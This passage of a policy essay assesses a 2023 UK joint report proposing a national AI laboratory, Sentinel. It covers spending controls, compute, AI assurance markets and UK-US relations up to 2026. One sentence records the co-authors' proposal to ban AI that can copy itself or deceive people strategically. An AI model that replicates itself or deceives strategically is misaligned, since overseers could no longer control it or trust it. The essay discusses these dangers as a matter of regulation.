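Spending controls are slow, but they exist because people who want public money tend to overrate their own projects. The co-authors were right that nobody can say in advance what research will discover. But a business case also covers what the work will cost, what else the money could fund, and when to stop, and a research team can answer those questions.

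The Vaccine Taskforce is a weaker precedent than it looks. It worked in an emergency, and anyone could count the vaccines it bought. Coleman and Lawrence list its clear, measurable aims among the main reasons for its success. Westgarth and his co-authors wanted similar freedoms for a body whose mission they had deliberately left open. Parliament would have had very little to judge the body by without a business case or a measurable target.

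It is also unclear how much of an obstacle Treasury rules were. According to the National Audit Office, DSIT spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024–25, about eleven times the Institute's annual budget. This supports the co-authors' case for looser rules if slow approvals caused the underspend. But if the department had too few projects ready to fund, looser rules would mostly have made it easier to fund bad ones.

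Exceptions to the normal hiring rules also reduce public trust, even when the people appointed are good. The Civil Service Commission (2024) raised that concern when it wrote to departments about recent appointments made this way. The Institute's later hiring arrangement seems a sensible compromise because it allowed quick decisions, with time limits and published records. The government could treat spending similarly, by giving the Institute a fixed budget to commit without prior approval and auditing the spending afterwards.

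## How was the body meant to serve growth, safety and the alliance with the United States?

Westgarth and his co-authors thought that work on AI safety could help the British economy. Macon-Cooney and colleagues never set out the whole argument in one place, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. The state hires frontier researchers, through the Taskforce and Sentinel, and learns what advanced AI can do.
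2. A regulator that understands the technology can write flexible rules aimed at real dangers, so it doesn't need broad ones.
3. Companies, researchers and investors prefer these rules to the European Union's, and come to Britain.
4. Testing creates a market for AI assurance, the independent checking of AI systems, which British firms can sell abroad.
5. A stronger industry and a respected public laboratory give Britain more influence over how other countries control AI.

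When Westgarth summarised the report on the day it came out, he called new institutions for developing safe AI "the UK's real competitive advantage".

The first step has the best evidence. The co-authors pointed out that the latest AI strategies of the government, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Cambridge contained little or nothing about large language models, so ministers' usual advisers were clearly out of date.

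The second step is an assumption, because a regulator that understands a technology may well want stricter rules if what it finds is alarming. The Institute's warning to the prime minister in November 2026 about the limits of current safety methods gave little support to the case for lighter regulation.

For the third step, the co-authors cited a letter to the European Parliament in which the Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network, an open-source group, warned that the EU's draft AI Act would entrench large firms and limit academic freedom. Even if the group was right, people wouldn't necessarily move to Britain. A British company that sells in the EU has to meet EU rules, whatever the rules are at home. The co-authors seem to have known this, because they wanted British companies to be able to choose to be assessed against EU standards so that they could export.

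The fourth step relied on a government roadmap and an analogy: Britain already exports many services, particularly in finance and insurance, so it should be good at selling assurance too. The co-authors expected the government to start the market by buying assurance itself. But auditors have so many customers largely because the law requires companies to have their accounts audited. Under lighter AI rules, fewer companies would need their systems checked, so the third and fourth steps conflict.

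Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the assurance industry with 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year for the British economy. They also cite a government estimate, which looks very optimistic, that it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right policies. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the Institute. They name three organisations in the "ecosystem" that emerged around the Institute and the 2023 summit, but at least two of them, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the company Faculty, predate both. They note that supporting assurance firms would take the Institute beyond its current remit, so ministers have yet to assign it this part of the plan.

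### Compute, with conditions

The co-authors' compute proposals linked growth and safety more directly. In 2023 the government planned to provide researchers with 3,000 accelerators, or specialised AI chips. Westgarth and his co-authors objected that this was a tenth of what OpenAI had used to train one model, and asked for 30,000. They also wanted Britain to have an exascale supercomputer, capable of a billion billion calculations a second, within a year instead of by 2026. On the government's timetable, the whole British state would have had about enough compute in 2026 to train GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained in 2022.

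The tenfold increase was less extravagant than it sounds, because it would have given academics and start-ups as many chips as one company had already used for one model.

To get larger allocations, users would have to accept more outside scrutiny and show that they were using the compute responsibly, as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had suggested earlier. Qualified researchers would also get access to frontier models through the cloud, where the state could track what they did and nobody would have to hand over a copy of the model. The same chips would help British companies grow and give the state some control over what people built with them.

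These conditions only bind people who need public compute, and the most powerful companies don't. In 2023 Meta bought 30 times as many of Nvidia's leading AI chips as the British government bought for its research facility, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access* (2023). The joint report also made two broader proposals. Commercial compute providers would check the identity of their largest customers, much as banks do, and AI laboratories would report training runs above a threshold such as the compute used for GPT-4. Identity checks would miss companies that own their data centres. The reporting proposal would cover those companies, but it said laboratories should be "required or encouraged" to report, which left open whether reporting would be mandatory.

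They also wanted the government to use its supercomputer purchases to support British industry, and to consider subsidising domestic chips even if they were not the best available. Westgarth's current employer could benefit from this policy. But if the government bought slower chips, researchers, including those working on safety, would get less compute for the same money.

Progress on compute has been uneven. The new Labour government shelved the planned exascale machine in August 2024 and revived it in June 2025. In between, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* recommended expanding the researchers' computing facility at least twentyfold by 2030. This was a larger expansion than Westgarth and his co-authors had wanted, but years later than they had wanted it.

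### Between Brussels and Washington

The co-authors wanted Britain to diverge from EU regulation, which they thought was too heavy and likely to make Europe a less relevant market. Britain would broadly align with American standards in the near term, but might move away from them once its own regulator had learned enough to do better.

Following Washington was the light-touch option in 2023, but it may not remain so. President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October 2026 that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. British ministers have also shown renewed interest in working with Europe. In June the business secretary, Peter Kyle, suggested a technology partnership with the EU similar to Britain's with the United States, as Martuscelli (2026) reported in *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*.

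The co-authors proposed Sentinel to turn Britain from a follower into a leader. They compared it to CERN, the physics laboratory that European countries run together, and to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Britain would start Sentinel alone and invite allies to join, and within five years Sentinel would become the core of an international regulator. They thought the EU had used membership of Horizon Europe, its research programme, as a bargaining chip against Britain and Switzerland, and they wanted Britain to promise never to do the same with Sentinel.

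Beyond this coalition, they wanted all countries, including China, to agree on loose principles, and the United Nations to negotiate rules on the most urgent dangers. They also wanted governments to discuss outright international bans, for example on AI that can copy itself or deceive people strategically. They thought highly capable AI agents might prove too dangerous to develop. In 2023 agents were barely a product, so the co-authors could favour light regulation and still consider a ban on them. Companies now sell agents widely, and a government that banned them would give up much of the growth.

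Britain has built part of the coalition. In May 2026 the Institute agreed to share research and information on frontier AI with its Australian counterpart, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. In October Britain renewed a similar partnership with Canada, under which the two countries will explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). These agreements are between separate national bodies, and neither creates a common laboratory or regulator. The Institute doesn't appear to want to become a regulator, since it wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

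### Did Washington hesitate?

The plan depended on the co-authors' prediction that the American government "would likely be hesitant to carry out public-sector research". As evidence, they compared its spending on NASA in one year of the space race ($42 billion in today's money) with its spending on non-defence AI research in 2022 ($1.73 billion).

A comparison with Britain would have been more useful. The US government was spending roughly five to seven times as much on AI as the co-authors thought Britain was, but the US economy was about eight times as large, so the two governments look about equally hesitant.

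The prediction failed within five months. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month as Britain, and the two governments signed an agreement on 1 April 2024. They intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and explore staff exchanges, according to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). The AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* also mentioned sharing access to models, which was potentially more useful than the joint test, since anyone can test a public model without an agreement.

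The co-authors' point about money was reasonable, at least at first. In 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute, less than a tenth of the Taskforce's start-up funding.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), four months after Britain had dropped "Safety" from its own institute's name. That September the two countries signed a Technology Prosperity Deal. The deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership between the two institutes, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), which also celebrated the export of American technology.

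Three months later the United States suspended the deal. British officials said Washington had pushed for concessions in areas of trade outside the technology partnership, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). The co-authors had wanted Britain to renounce this kind of leverage with Sentinel. Talks restarted in early 2026, but Kirkwood's *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026) reported in October that the two sides still disagreed over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules.

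The testers seem to have kept working together throughout. The Institute still named its American counterpart, which had by then become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as a partner that month. The American centre now helps test frontier models before release. Reuters reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) that the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to bring its leadership closer to decisions on AI.

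So the US government went from having no public testing body to wanting one under close control, and this weakened Britain's position. In September the White House insisted on reviewing new models before the Institute saw them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted the reason as "because they're American companies". Good relations between the two governments did not prevent this. On the day OpenAI and Anthropic launched those models, Koopman (2026), in *Burnham and Trump strike UK-US defence AI deal*, reported a new agreement between them on military AI.

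### What British governments did with the strategy

Since 2025, governments have actively pursued the growth half of the strategy. The 2025 spending review gave the Sovereign AI Unit up to £500 million, about twice what it gave the Institute. Investing in companies costs more than testing models, and the state may get some of the money back, so the difference doesn't prove that ministers cared twice as much about growth.

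The government has been much slower with regulation. In the King's Speech of July 2024, it said it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful AI models, but by December 2026 it had not delivered a bill. The co-authors had justified light rules by promising an expert regulator alongside them. Britain has the light rules and the experts, but the experts have no enforcement powers.

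Andy Burnham's position is closer to the joint report's on diplomacy than on timing. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a compact that also covers independent checks and the disclosure of risks. Westgarth and his co-authors had also proposed a global declaration, built on "preserving human intent and authority over AI systems", and they wanted to involve China, which is a G20 member. But Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, while the co-authors wrote that Britain "cannot wait" before it begins regulating, or wait for others to write the rules.

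### Growth, influence and the technology companies

One objection to British policy is that pursuing growth has made the government too dependent on the companies it might need to regulate. American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside the Technology Prosperity Deal, mostly to build AI infrastructure. Fattahi (2025), in *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, warns that relying on American cloud companies for compute makes it hard to switch suppliers and puts British control of data at risk.

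Ministers are already under pressure. Days before Burnham took office, British diplomats were reassuring Trump officials that he wouldn't target American technology firms, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). A government that feels it must give such assurances will struggle to make the same firms submit their models for testing.

The joint report is open to a milder version of this criticism, because it proposed abolishing the government's AI Council and giving priority to advice from "leading global tech companies". It thanked three people from DeepMind and one from the British chip company Graphcore, but also three from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which became one of the sharpest critics of voluntary testing. The report also expressed fears about the power of AI companies, so it was hardly naive about the industry.

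They would answer the criticism by saying that a country without AI capability has no say over safety. They wrote that without something like Sentinel, Britain could become "irrelevant" to the technology and have "no meaningful influence over its safe development".

This argument is convincing when applied to the ability to test AI. Britain's influence since 2023 has come mainly from the Institute's staff and tools, which other governments have wanted to use or copy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it even helps that Britain is not an AI superpower, because the Institute can act as an honest broker on technical questions.

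The reply is weaker as a defence of growth policy in general. An American company's data centre in Britain gives ministers no say over when that company shares a new model. Growth probably helps safety most through the labour market. The co-authors thought DeepMind had drawn exceptional researchers to London, and the Institute has since recruited from DeepMind. Without a local industry, the Institute would have to persuade many more of its experts to move to Britain for a civil service salary.
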